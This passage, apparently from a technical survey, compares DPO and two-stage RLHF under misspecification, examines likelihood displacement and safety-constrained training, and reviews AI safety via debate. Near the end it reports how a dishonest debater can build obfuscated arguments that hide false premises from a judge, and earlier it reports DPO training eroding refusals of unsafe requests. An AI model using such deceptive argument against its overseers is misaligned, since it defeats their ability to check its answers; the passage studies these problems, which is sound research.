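With s = −0.5 and this δ, the model fits all three pairs perfectly, so the counts no longer matter. For large β, two-stage RLHF also gives s = −0.5. More generally, the policy and δ together can represent any reward, and the paper proves that AuxDPO's minimizer approaches the RLHF solution as β grows.

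In practice, δ is two extra numbers per comparison in the dataset, one for each response, and a penalty replaces the exact condition. For large models, the implementation applies this penalty to one batch of comparisons at a time. A batch contains far fewer responses than the model has weights, so the gradients of different responses are usually linearly independent, and only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly. Because AuxDPO reduces to DPO when δ = 0, the implementation keeps δ away from zero and allows some violation of the condition, so the theorem does not cover it.

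Gopalan and colleagues nevertheless report good results for AuxDPO. They trained three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and tested how often they gave the better response a higher score than the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. They also had the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, generate answers to MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Before this training, it got 25.4 percent correct. After training on a general preference dataset, it got 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. After training on questions from the test's own distribution, it got 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO.

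They then limited how much of each model they trained. AuxDPO's advantage was clear when they trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it, where one would expect misspecification to be worst. That supports their explanation, but the extra variables could also help by absorbing unusual or mislabelled comparisons. The experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, but not with two-stage RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is meant to recover.

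### Four cases

In RLHF, the reward model class may be too small to contain the true reward, and the policy class may be too small to contain the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when neither, one, or both classes are too small, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization. They judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class lacks the true reward |
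|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both methods find the optimal policy | DPO finds the optimal policy, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class lacks the optimal policy** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either can win |

One small example covers both cases in which only one class is misspecified. Let A and B have a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and suppose each pair is compared equally often. Suppose again that the policy gives A, B and C probabilities in proportion to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). Comparisons of A with C push θ up, and comparisons of B with C push it down. These effects cancel, so DPO stays at θ = 0 for any β, and C keeps a probability of 33 percent. Two-stage RLHF can do better by favouring either A or B. At θ = 2, the probability of C falls to 12 percent and the expected reward rises from 0.67 to 0.88. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is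 less than 0.07.

If the policy is unrestricted and the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, the reward model must score C exactly halfway between A and B. Its best fit gives all three the same score, so the policy trained on it stays uniform. DPO has no such restriction and finds the optimal policy.

When the reward and policy classes are both misspecified, which method does better depends on how the classes relate. If the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards that the policy class can encode, the two methods fit the same functions to the same data and return the same policy. For cases where one class is larger than the other, Shi and colleagues construct examples in which RLHF returns the better policy and examples in which DPO does. The method with the larger class can still do worse, because a closer fit to people's choices does not always give a better policy.

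Online DPO collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses during training. This can make it outperform RLHF trained on a fixed dataset when the reward and policy classes encode the same rewards and both are misspecified. It does not reliably help when only the policy class is misspecified. Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO and both fall short of RLHF, even when online DPO chooses comparisons with a method designed to make its objective resemble that of RLHF.

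RLHF's advantage in the table depends on optimizing the second stage exactly. Developers usually optimize it with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which may not find the best policy in a class of neural networks.

### Why the policy has the harder target

A reward model reads a complete response and scores it. A language model has to choose each token, or word piece, before it knows how the response will end. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy token by token:

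π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π₀(next token | text so far) · exp(q*/β).

For the last token, q* is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token,

q* = β log E[exp(q* of the following token/β)],

where the average is over what π₀ would write next. The policy thus has to encode how well π₀ is likely to finish from every possible beginning.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β = 0.2. π₀ finishes correctly half the time after one opening and 1 percent of the time after another. The q* values of these openings are about 0.86 and 0.18, so the optimal policy multiplies π₀'s odds of choosing the better opening over the worse one by about 30. A reward model only has to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, which doesn't require estimating these success rates.

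This is a reason to expect the policy class to be misspecified more often than a reward class of the same size. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the idea in computer science that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. The paper's hypothesis also requires that simple rewards in the reward class can be learned from fewer examples. Without this condition, a reward class that mirrors the policy class offers no obvious saving in data, because it contains just as many candidates.

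Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF can learn more accurately than DPO from the same number of comparisons, even when both classes are realizable. In their task a response has two tokens, and the part of the reward to be learned depends on only k of d features. A reward model that uses this sparsity can reach a mean squared error in reward differences of order k log d/n from n comparisons. The policy's target mixes the reward with the behaviour of π₀, which makes nearly all d features relevant, so DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d². With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's error bound is about 14 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

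The gap in practice may be smaller. The favourable rate comes from an estimator that limits the number of features used, and such an estimator is generally hard to compute. For a practical alternative, the paper proves only a rate of √(k log d/n), which is no better than d/n when n is above d². Real rewards may also not be sparse enough. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2 and 7.5 percent of the features of a frozen network. With 4,000 features and 5 percent in use, the ratio of d to k log d would be about 2.4. The gap disappears if the policy and reward model are both linear in features of the whole response, instead of working token by token, because they then have the same optimal weights.

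### Tests on language models

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million weights, on a dataset about the safety of AI responses. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of the network's blocks. To weaken the reward model, they trained only the last block and the output layer. For a strong reward model, they used the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO and repeated each run three times.

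The results followed the table. RLHF did better with a strong reward and a weak policy, and DPO did better with a weak reward and a strong policy. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which the paper attributes to an especially weak reward model. When both are strong, the optimal policies coincide in theory, but RLHF came to outperform DPO as the researchers scaled the reward up from 0.4 to 4 times its normal size. They had also predicted this, because online DPO's objective approximates the RLHF objective during training, and the approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows.

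A final experiment compared ordinary reward models with DPO's implicit rewards, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The reward models were more accurate at predicting both which response was better and which was safer, particularly when data were scarce.

These experiments show that relative capacity matters in the predicted direction, but they do not establish whether any class contained its target. Freezing half of a network also changes how easily it trains, and RLHF does not have to learn a reward from comparisons when it is given the true one.

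Results from larger studies are mixed. Shi and colleagues cite Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF outperformed DPO on safety and programming tasks when the reward signal was perfect, and Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF could outperform DPO when it had a good reward model. Shi and colleagues also report that when Swamy and colleagues experimented on a model with 1.4 billion weights, online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO, as one would expect if the policy class limited performance.

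By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights. Shi and colleagues attribute the sentiment result to a weak reward model, which fits their theory, but PPO may also have failed to find the best policy for the reward it had. None of these comparisons measures how far the true reward is from the reward class or the optimal policy is from the policy class, so the results can be consistent with the four-case theory without testing its assumptions.

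### Binary rewards and the filtered model

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that scores correct responses 1 and incorrect responses 0. The reward is then exact, and any misspecification is in the policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what the RLHF objective does in this setting.

Many policies can earn a perfect score, because a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. Among these policies, the KL penalty favors the one with the lowest KL divergence from π₀. This is the filtered model, which is π₀ with all incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The optimal unrestricted policy approaches the filtered model as β shrinks towards zero. If π₀ is right 10 percent of the time, the optimal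 unrestricted policy at β = 0.23 is right about 90 percent of the time.

One can sample from the filtered model by running π₀ until the checker accepts a response. Writing it as a single language model is harder, because the probability of each token must become

π₀(next token | text so far) · V(after that token)/V(before it),

where V is the chance that π₀ will go on to finish correctly. Like q*, this depends on everything that might follow. Dymetman cites proofs that for some standard language models and simple checkers, no model of the same kind can match the filtered version.

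Memorizing one correct response is much easier, since it only requires a high probability for the right token at each position. For two policies π and π′, the difference in the objective is

difference in accuracy − β · [KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π′‖π₀)].

When β is small, any gain in accuracy outweighs a loss of variety. If the class does not contain the filtered model, its best policies may produce very few different answers. RLHF still finds the best policy in the class by this measure, but that policy can be far from the one an unrestricted class would give.

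Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The starting model is correct about 35 percent of the time. In the trained policy, the last token can depend on the middle one but not on the first, so the policy can't represent the filtered model. With β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone.

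Language models trained with automatic checkers show a similar pattern. Several studies have found that these models solve more problems than the original model on a single attempt, but can solve fewer when both get many attempts.

One alternative is to minimize KL(filtered model‖π), which heavily penalizes a policy for missing correct answers that π₀ would have given. The reverse, KL(π‖filtered model), is infinite for any policy that gives an incorrect response nonzero probability, as every standard language model does. In the three-token example, the alternative preserves variety, but the resulting policy is correct only 39 percent of the time. Within the restricted class, accuracy and variety trade off, and which one is reduced depends on the objective. The trade-off may be milder for large models. Dymetman cites Li and colleagues (2025), in whose work similar alternatives improved results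 for both single and repeated attempts.

In the example, misspecification explains why the policy loses six of the nine correct sequences, but not why it collapses from the remaining three to one. A policy of this form that is always correct can produce at most three different sequences, because the middle token has to determine the other two. A policy that picks a first token at random and then repeats it twice is in the class, is always correct and is closer to π₀ than a policy that always writes 000. If π₀ were uniform, for instance, the objective at β = 0.1 would be 0.78 for the varied policy and 0.67 for the constant one. The collapse to 000 therefore happens because gradient training fails to find the exact maximizer.

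A further experiment points to the same cause. When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the class contained the filtered model, but the policy still collapsed when trained with a small β. Early pressure to become accurate drove the policy towards a single answer before it could get near the filtered model. Starting the small-β training from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

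## Convex over policies but not over weights: gradient training and safety constraints

Dymetman's policy collapsed to a single answer even when its class contained the optimal policy, so a large enough class does not ensure that gradient training finds the optimum. Convexity could, but whether an objective is convex depends on which quantities training adjusts. One can describe a tabular policy by its probabilities or by its logits, which are scores z_y that give each response y a probability proportional to exp(z_y). The RLHF objective is maximized, so it needs to be concave. It is concave in the probabilities, because average reward is linear in them and the penalty subtracted from it, β KL(π‖π₀), is convex. It is not concave in the logits. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and β is small, the objective is close to the S-shaped curve σ(z₁ − z₂). The DPO loss, which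 is minimized, is convex in the logits but not in the probabilities. Training a language model adjusts its weights, and in general the RLHF objective is not concave in the weights and the DPO loss is not convex in them.

### One step on one comparison

Let w be the preferred response in a comparison and l the rejected one. The DPO loss on this pair is

−log σ(β(z_w − z_l) + c),

where c depends only on π₀. The function −log σ is convex and its argument is linear in the logits, so the loss is convex in them. No other logit appears in it. A gradient step therefore raises z_w by some amount η, lowers z_l by the same amount and leaves the rest alone.

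The log-probability of a response changes, to first order, by the change in its own logit minus the average change under the policy, which is η(π_w − π_l). This gives

- η(1 − π_w + π_l) for the preferred response,
- −η(1 + π_w − π_l) for the rejected response,
- −η(π_w − π_l) for every other response.

The first expression is positive whenever π_w is below 1, so the preferred response always gains probability. If π_w = 0.5 and π_l = 0.3, a step with η = 0.1 raises π_w to about 0.54. Large steps also raise π_w. With many comparisons, a response that is preferred in one pair can still lose probability, and it should if both responses in that pair are worse than most others.

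In a network, the logits share weights. Suppose a policy has one weight u, which starts at 0, and three possible answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", with starting probabilities of 90, 4 and 6 percent. Raising u by 1 changes their logits by −1, −2 and +1 respectively. If people prefer "No" to "Never", DPO raises u, because that widens the gap between their logits. At u = 2, the odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from about 22 to 1 to about 166 to 1, which lowers the loss. But the probability of "No" has fallen to 22 percent, and that of "Yes" has risen to 78 percent.

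The loss in this example is convex in u, so convexity alone does not protect the preferred response. In the tabular case, the protection comes from giving each response its own logit.

### Likelihood displacement

Several groups had noticed this fall in the probability of preferred responses in DPO before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier explanations included limited model capacity, interference between training examples and the many tokens in a response. To exclude the last two, Razin and colleagues trained language models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability still fell by at least 21 percentage points in every run. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. In one harmless case,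 Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", moved nearly all of its probability from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or spacing.

Their explanation uses the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and each possible next token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A training step on one comparison moves the hidden vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If the tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

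For longer responses, their theory yields a similarity score,

S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²,

where S_w and S_l are the sums of the hidden vectors along the preferred and rejected responses. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely trainable, which they aren't in a real network, but the score worked well in practice. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 comparisons taken from five levels of the score. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

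In an experiment on refusals, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and DPO then trained each model to prefer refusing over complying. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

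Keeping only the 5 percent of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a dataset with human labels and responses from many different models caused no displacement. These results suggest that the danger comes mostly from comparisons between near-duplicates, which are common when a model that already behaves fairly well generates its own training pairs. DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, so displacement is probably often benign in that setting.

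Razin and colleagues analyze gradient steps, so their results don't show whether training for longer or with a better optimizer would undo the damage. These changes would not always undo it, because in the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, the best response lost probability even at the exact minimizer of the DPO loss.

### Rewards for unfamiliar wording

Sharing weights also lets a model learn about responses that are not in its data. In the tabular calculation, every response outside the pair changes by the same factor, so the step does not make the better ones more likely relative to the worse ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in implicit rewards.

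One study compared two reward models built from the same language model and trained with the same data and loss. The explicit model applies a linear head to the hidden vector for the whole response. The implicit model computes the reward from the policy's log-probabilities, as in DPO. The study's theorem assumes that the hidden vectors are frozen, that responses are one token long, and that both models can fit every training comparison. Under these assumptions, training either model is logistic regression, which is convex, and gradient descent brings both losses to zero.

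The two models still behave differently on tokens absent from training. In the implicit model, each comparison changes only the vectors of its two tokens, so two unseen tokens keep their equal initial implicit rewards and the model ranks them no better than chance. The explicit model applies one head to every response. The head's direction converges to the one that separates the training pairs by the widest margin, and the head can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden vectors of good and bad responses are suitably positioned. Convexity therefore guarantees a low training loss here without guaranteeing good predictions on unseen tokens.

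In an experiment with longer responses and no frozen weights, the models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases, explicit reward models were right every time and implicit ones about 2 percent of the time. The implicit models' accuracy is far below the theorem's 50 percent, probably because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of other wordings that fit the same context.

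The results were less extreme with six chat models of 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on a general preference dataset:

| Test responses | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| From the same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The advantage of implicit rewards on mathematics and code remains unexplained, so the paper does not show that explicit rewards always generalize better.

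Razin and colleagues also test the idea that an implicit reward model is worse than an explicit one because it has to produce good responses as well as recognize them. They prove that an implicit model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability starts out negligible, it can stay negligible. In one task, the models had to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right on 99.3 percent of test comparisons and the explicit one on 98.0 percent, but the implicit model failed to produce any correct routes. The difficulty of producing answers may still explain why DPO and RLHF end up with different policies, since a policy is judged by the answers it produces.

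### Accurate rewards with a flat objective

Two-stage RLHF avoids implicit rewards but has an optimization problem of its own. For a tabular policy, the slope of the average reward with respect to the logit of response y is

π_y (r_y − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. The squares of these slopes add up to at most the variance of the reward under the policy. If the responses that the policy typically writes have nearly equal rewards, the objective is nearly flat, however well the reward model ranks them. The KL penalty doesn't help, since its slope is zero at the starting policy.

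Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50, 49.9 and 0.1 percent, and B is the best and C the worst. A reward model that scores them 0.99, 1 and −1 ranks them correctly, but the slope for B is only about 0.0035. Another scores them −1, 1 and 0, which wrongly ranks C above A, and its slope for B is about 0.5. Both models use the full range from −1 to 1, so rescaling them to a common range would not remove the difference. The accurate model's slope is small because it scores A and B almost equally and uses most of its range to separate them from C, which the policy almost never writes.

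Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance at the start)^(−1/3),

for language models in general and not only for tabular policies. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this lower bound ten times longer. A small slope at the start would not be enough to prove it, because the policy might soon reach steeper ground. The proof therefore also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink with the variance. For tabular policies, they show that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can even raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. These results assume exact gradients and very small steps.

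Since the objective is concave in the probabilities, the flatness comes from following the gradient in the logits or weights. The natural policy gradient algorithm corrects for this in theory, but it has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the model.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on several rewards, all normalized to the same scale. An existing reward model served as the true reward. Five others were trained on labels it produced, and they ranked between 59 and 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. A further reward kept the true ranking but shrank the differences between responses, which reduced the variance to 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models. The policy trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly than those trained on the learned ones.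 After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with improvement in the reward used for training and 0.83 with improvement in the true reward.

These correlations rest on a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be slow. Surprisingly, in the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The advantage was temporary because the true reward levels off sooner under a learned model and may then fall. High variance alone is not enough. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained.

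This gives explicit reward models another possible advantage. In the comparison by Razin and colleagues, explicit models separated responses more widely than implicit ones, even after normalization.

### Replacing a safety limit with a penalty

Developers may want the most helpful policy that also meets a safety requirement. Let h(x, y) be a response's safety score minus the average score that they require. The constrained problem is to maximize the usual RLHF objective subject to E[h] ≥ 0. The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a term in the objective:

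L(π, λ) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) + λE[h].

For a fixed λ ≥ 0, this is ordinary RLHF with the reward r + λh. The highest value of L over all policies is never below the best value of the constrained problem. Strong duality holds if the two are equal for the best choice of λ.

Strong duality can fail when the set of policies isn't convex. Leave out the KL penalty and suppose that only three policies are available and that average harm must not exceed 0.5:

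| Policy | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |

C is the best permitted policy, but no penalty on harm selects it, because A scores highest when λ is below 1, B when λ is above 1, and the two tie at 1. The penalized problem's lowest value is 0.5, which leaves a duality gap of 0.2. If developers can choose between A and B by coin toss for each conversation, they get an average reward of 0.5 and average harm of 0.5, which beats C and closes the gap. But a limit on average harm is weak, since it allows half of the conversations to be with A.

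For an agent that acts over many steps, the training problem seems to lose its convexity even over the set of all policies. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it takes the right action at two steps in a row, and a wrong action ends the episode. A policy that chooses correctly with probability p at each step succeeds with probability p². Averaging the action probabilities of the policies p = 0 and p = 1 gives p = 1/2, which succeeds 1/4 of the time, while the average of their success rates is 1/2.

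*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that strong duality holds anyway. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected rewards are linear in this measure, and the measures of all policies form a convex set. In the example, the measure halfway between those of the two policies belongs to a policy that chooses correctly half the time at the first step and always at the second, so it succeeds half the time. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of how strict the limits are, and strong duality follows if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

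*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this theorem that constrained problems are fundamentally no harder than unconstrained ones, apart from the relatively simple task of finding λ. That conclusion assumes that every policy is available and the environment is known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example that has a duality gap even though every policy is available, because the policy must meet its limits under the worst of several possible transition models. The gap disappears if the transition model is known.

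### Finding the penalty before training

When a whole response counts as one action, the best policy for a given λ has the same closed form as in DPO's derivation, with r + λh as the reward. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use it to write the highest value of L as

D(λ) = β E_x log E_{y∼π₀} exp[(r(x, y) + λh(x, y))/β].

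The function D is convex in λ, and its slope is the average of h under the best policy for that λ. Where the slope is zero, the policy just meets the requirement. Computing D requires only scores for responses sampled from π₀, so developers can find λ first and then train the language model once. Earlier methods alternated between these two steps, updating the model for every new λ.

For example, suppose π₀ gives equal probability to a helpful but unsafe response with a reward of 1 and a safe response with a reward of 0, and β = 1. Ordinary RLHF would make the safe response 27 percent likely. If developers require 70 percent, the odds of the safe response, exp(λ − 1), must equal 0.7/0.3, so λ is about 1.85.

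Using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, Huang and colleagues found that D curved clearly around its minimum and that a simple gradient method quickly converged on λ. This optimization involves only one number per safety constraint, regardless of the language model's size. But the formula for D assumes a maximum over all policies, whereas the second stage trains a network.

### What a restricted policy class costs

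Paternain and colleagues measure a policy class's expressiveness by a number ε. For every possible policy, the class must contain one whose action probabilities in each state differ from that policy's by at most ε in total. Over many steps, the two policies' occupation measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for a discount factor γ of 0.99. They conclude that a sufficiently expressive network loses almost nothing.

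For single responses without a KL penalty, a short argument gives the size of the loss. If rewards and safety scores lie between −B and B, moving to a policy within ε changes each average by at most Bε. Make the safety requirement stricter by Bε and take the best policy of all under that stricter requirement. Some member of the class is within ε of it, and this member still meets the original requirement. Its reward is below the unrestricted optimum by at most

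(1 + λ)Bε,

where λ is the best penalty for the stricter problem. The λ term is the price of the stricter requirement, and the rest comes from the approximation. With B = 1, λ = 2 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.06. In the example of A, B and C, the coin toss is at a distance of 1 from the nearest available policy, so the bound says nothing useful.

No language model of fixed size closely approximates every policy, so ε in the original definition is large. But the argument only needs a model that closely approximates the best policy under the stricter requirement. That is more plausible, though developers can't check it directly, for the same reason they can't check whether DPO's policy class contains the optimal policy.

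The existence of a good policy also doesn't mean that training on the penalized reward returns it. Let π_λ be the best unrestricted policy at the λ that Huang and colleagues compute. With a KL penalty, exact training returns the member of the class with the lowest divergence κ from π_λ, as in ordinary RLHF. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' probabilities then differ by at most √(2κ) in total, so the average safety score can fall short of the requirement by at most B√(2κ). If the class contains π_λ, then κ = 0 and the policy meets the requirement exactly. With B = 1 and κ = 0.02, the shortfall could be as large as 0.2. Halving this bound requires reducing κ to a quarter of its value.

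Huang and colleagues report that their calculation predicted the safety improvements of the trained language models well. The calculation assumes an unrestricted policy, so this is indirect evidence that restricting the policy class had little effect in those experiments. Developers can also measure the trained model's safety and set a stricter requirement if it falls short.

### When the last policy matters

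Methods that update the policy and λ in turn can also oscillate. When the policy violates the limit, λ rises, the policy becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the cycle can repeat. Huang and colleagues note that such methods may fail to converge even though the problem is convex over policies. For convex problems, theorems often guarantee only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the optimum. Developers can set a tabular policy to that average, but averaging a network's weights over training doesn't average its policies. They could instead save many copies of the network and choose one at random for each conversation, though some of those copies would violate the limit.

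*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) therefore aims for a guarantee about the last policy. Optimistic methods use the most recent change in the gradient to predict the next gradient, which damps the cycling. When the policy is a network, however, the closed-form solution for a fixed λ is unavailable and the objective is not concave in the weights.

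*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the weights unchanged and applies the constraint when the model is in use. It finds λ by minimizing a convex function of one variable, as Huang and colleagues do, and then aims to sample from the closed-form policy itself. One can approximate this by drawing many responses from π₀ and choosing one with probability proportional to exp[(r + λh)/β]. This removes the error from restricting the policy class, but every answer takes more computation. If π₀ writes an acceptable response to some prompt only once in a thousand attempts, the method needs thousands of samples to answer that prompt reliably.

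## Where debate theorems use convexity and realizability

Tuning a safety penalty against a policy is a two-player game, and convexity over policies gives it a solution. Debate is also a two-player game, but both players are AI systems. It aims to get truthful answers to questions that a human judge could not answer alone. Debate theorems use convexity only for probability distributions, where it always holds, but they make strong realizability assumptions about what the debaters can compute.

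### The game and its complexity theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, both players should be truthful at equilibrium, and developers can then use the trained system's answers without running the debate.

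For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below a 1,000-bit number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, so is her count for at least one of the halves, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until a single number remains, after about 1,000 splits. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime, without looking at the other 10³⁰¹ or so.

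Irving and colleagues generalize this by replacing the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one system supplies a proof for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. With a debate of polynomial length and optimal play, it grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem has the form "there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice … such that the judge accepts", which is also the condition for Alice to have a winning strategy.

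*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, it can be settled by a debate in which the judge reads at most log s + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

The PSPACE theorem doesn't require convexity. In a finite game where players alternate and see every move, working backwards from the end gives the best move at each point, so no player needs to randomize. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This is the strongest form of realizability, since each player's class of strategies then contains the optimal one. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must know which half Alice has miscounted, and no known method for counting primes is fast enough for numbers of that size.

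### Randomized strategies and single networks

Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one with hidden information. Suppose Alice's argument has two steps, she hides a flaw in one of them, and Bob has time to check only one. If Alice always puts the flaw in the first step, Bob will check that step, so she should move the flaw to the second, and Bob should then check the second. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If each player instead picks a step by tossing a coin, Bob finds the flaw half the time and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

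The minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium of this kind. It requires each player's set of strategies to be convex, closed and bounded, and the payoff to be concave in the maximizing player's strategy and convex in the minimizing player's. Randomized strategies over a finite number of choices meet these conditions, because the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. It then makes no difference which player commits to a strategy first. In the example without coin tosses, the order does matter, because Bob always wins if Alice commits first and never wins if he commits first.

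A trained network is one point in the set of randomized strategies. A language model randomizes by sampling its words, but the distributions a fixed architecture can produce generally don't form a convex set. The minimax theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an equilibrium between two single networks.

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, prove an approximate minimax theorem for neural networks in three steps. They first let each player mix networks freely, which makes the strategy sets convex and gives an exact equilibrium. They then show that a mixture of a limited number of networks comes within ε of that equilibrium. Finally, they build one larger ReLU network that nearly reproduces the mixture. This gives a pair of networks, each with p weights, that no network with up to roughly ε√p weights can beat by more than about ε,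 ignoring constants and a logarithm. With p at ten billion and ε = 0.01, the guarantee covers only opponents with up to about 1,000 weights. The networks in the theorem also turn a single random number into a move, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to language models in a debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters' limited computing power is a more serious problem than the lack of an equilibrium. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes arguments that both debaters know are wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

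Their simplest example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is believed to be infeasible. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it again, and he almost certainly ends up at a true claim. Alice can do this even though she doesn't know where the factors are either.

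Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so different. But in debates between people about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build arguments that were hard to tell apart from honest ones. To do this, the debater keeps choosing relevant subclaims that would have about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough of them, the debater probably has several false premises to use. An honest argument can be equally long, with every step essential. In both cases, one debater tells the judge that the argument is sound, and the other says that it must contain a flaw somewhere.

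### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which they revised in July 2026, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true. Let q be the number of subclaims at each step, d the number of levels, and ρ a number of at least 1 that limits how delicate Alice's arguments may be. A debate runs as follows:

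1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw then comes out "true" with Bob's probability. Alice earns ρ^(−(d+1)) if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. She also breaks the claim into q subclaims.
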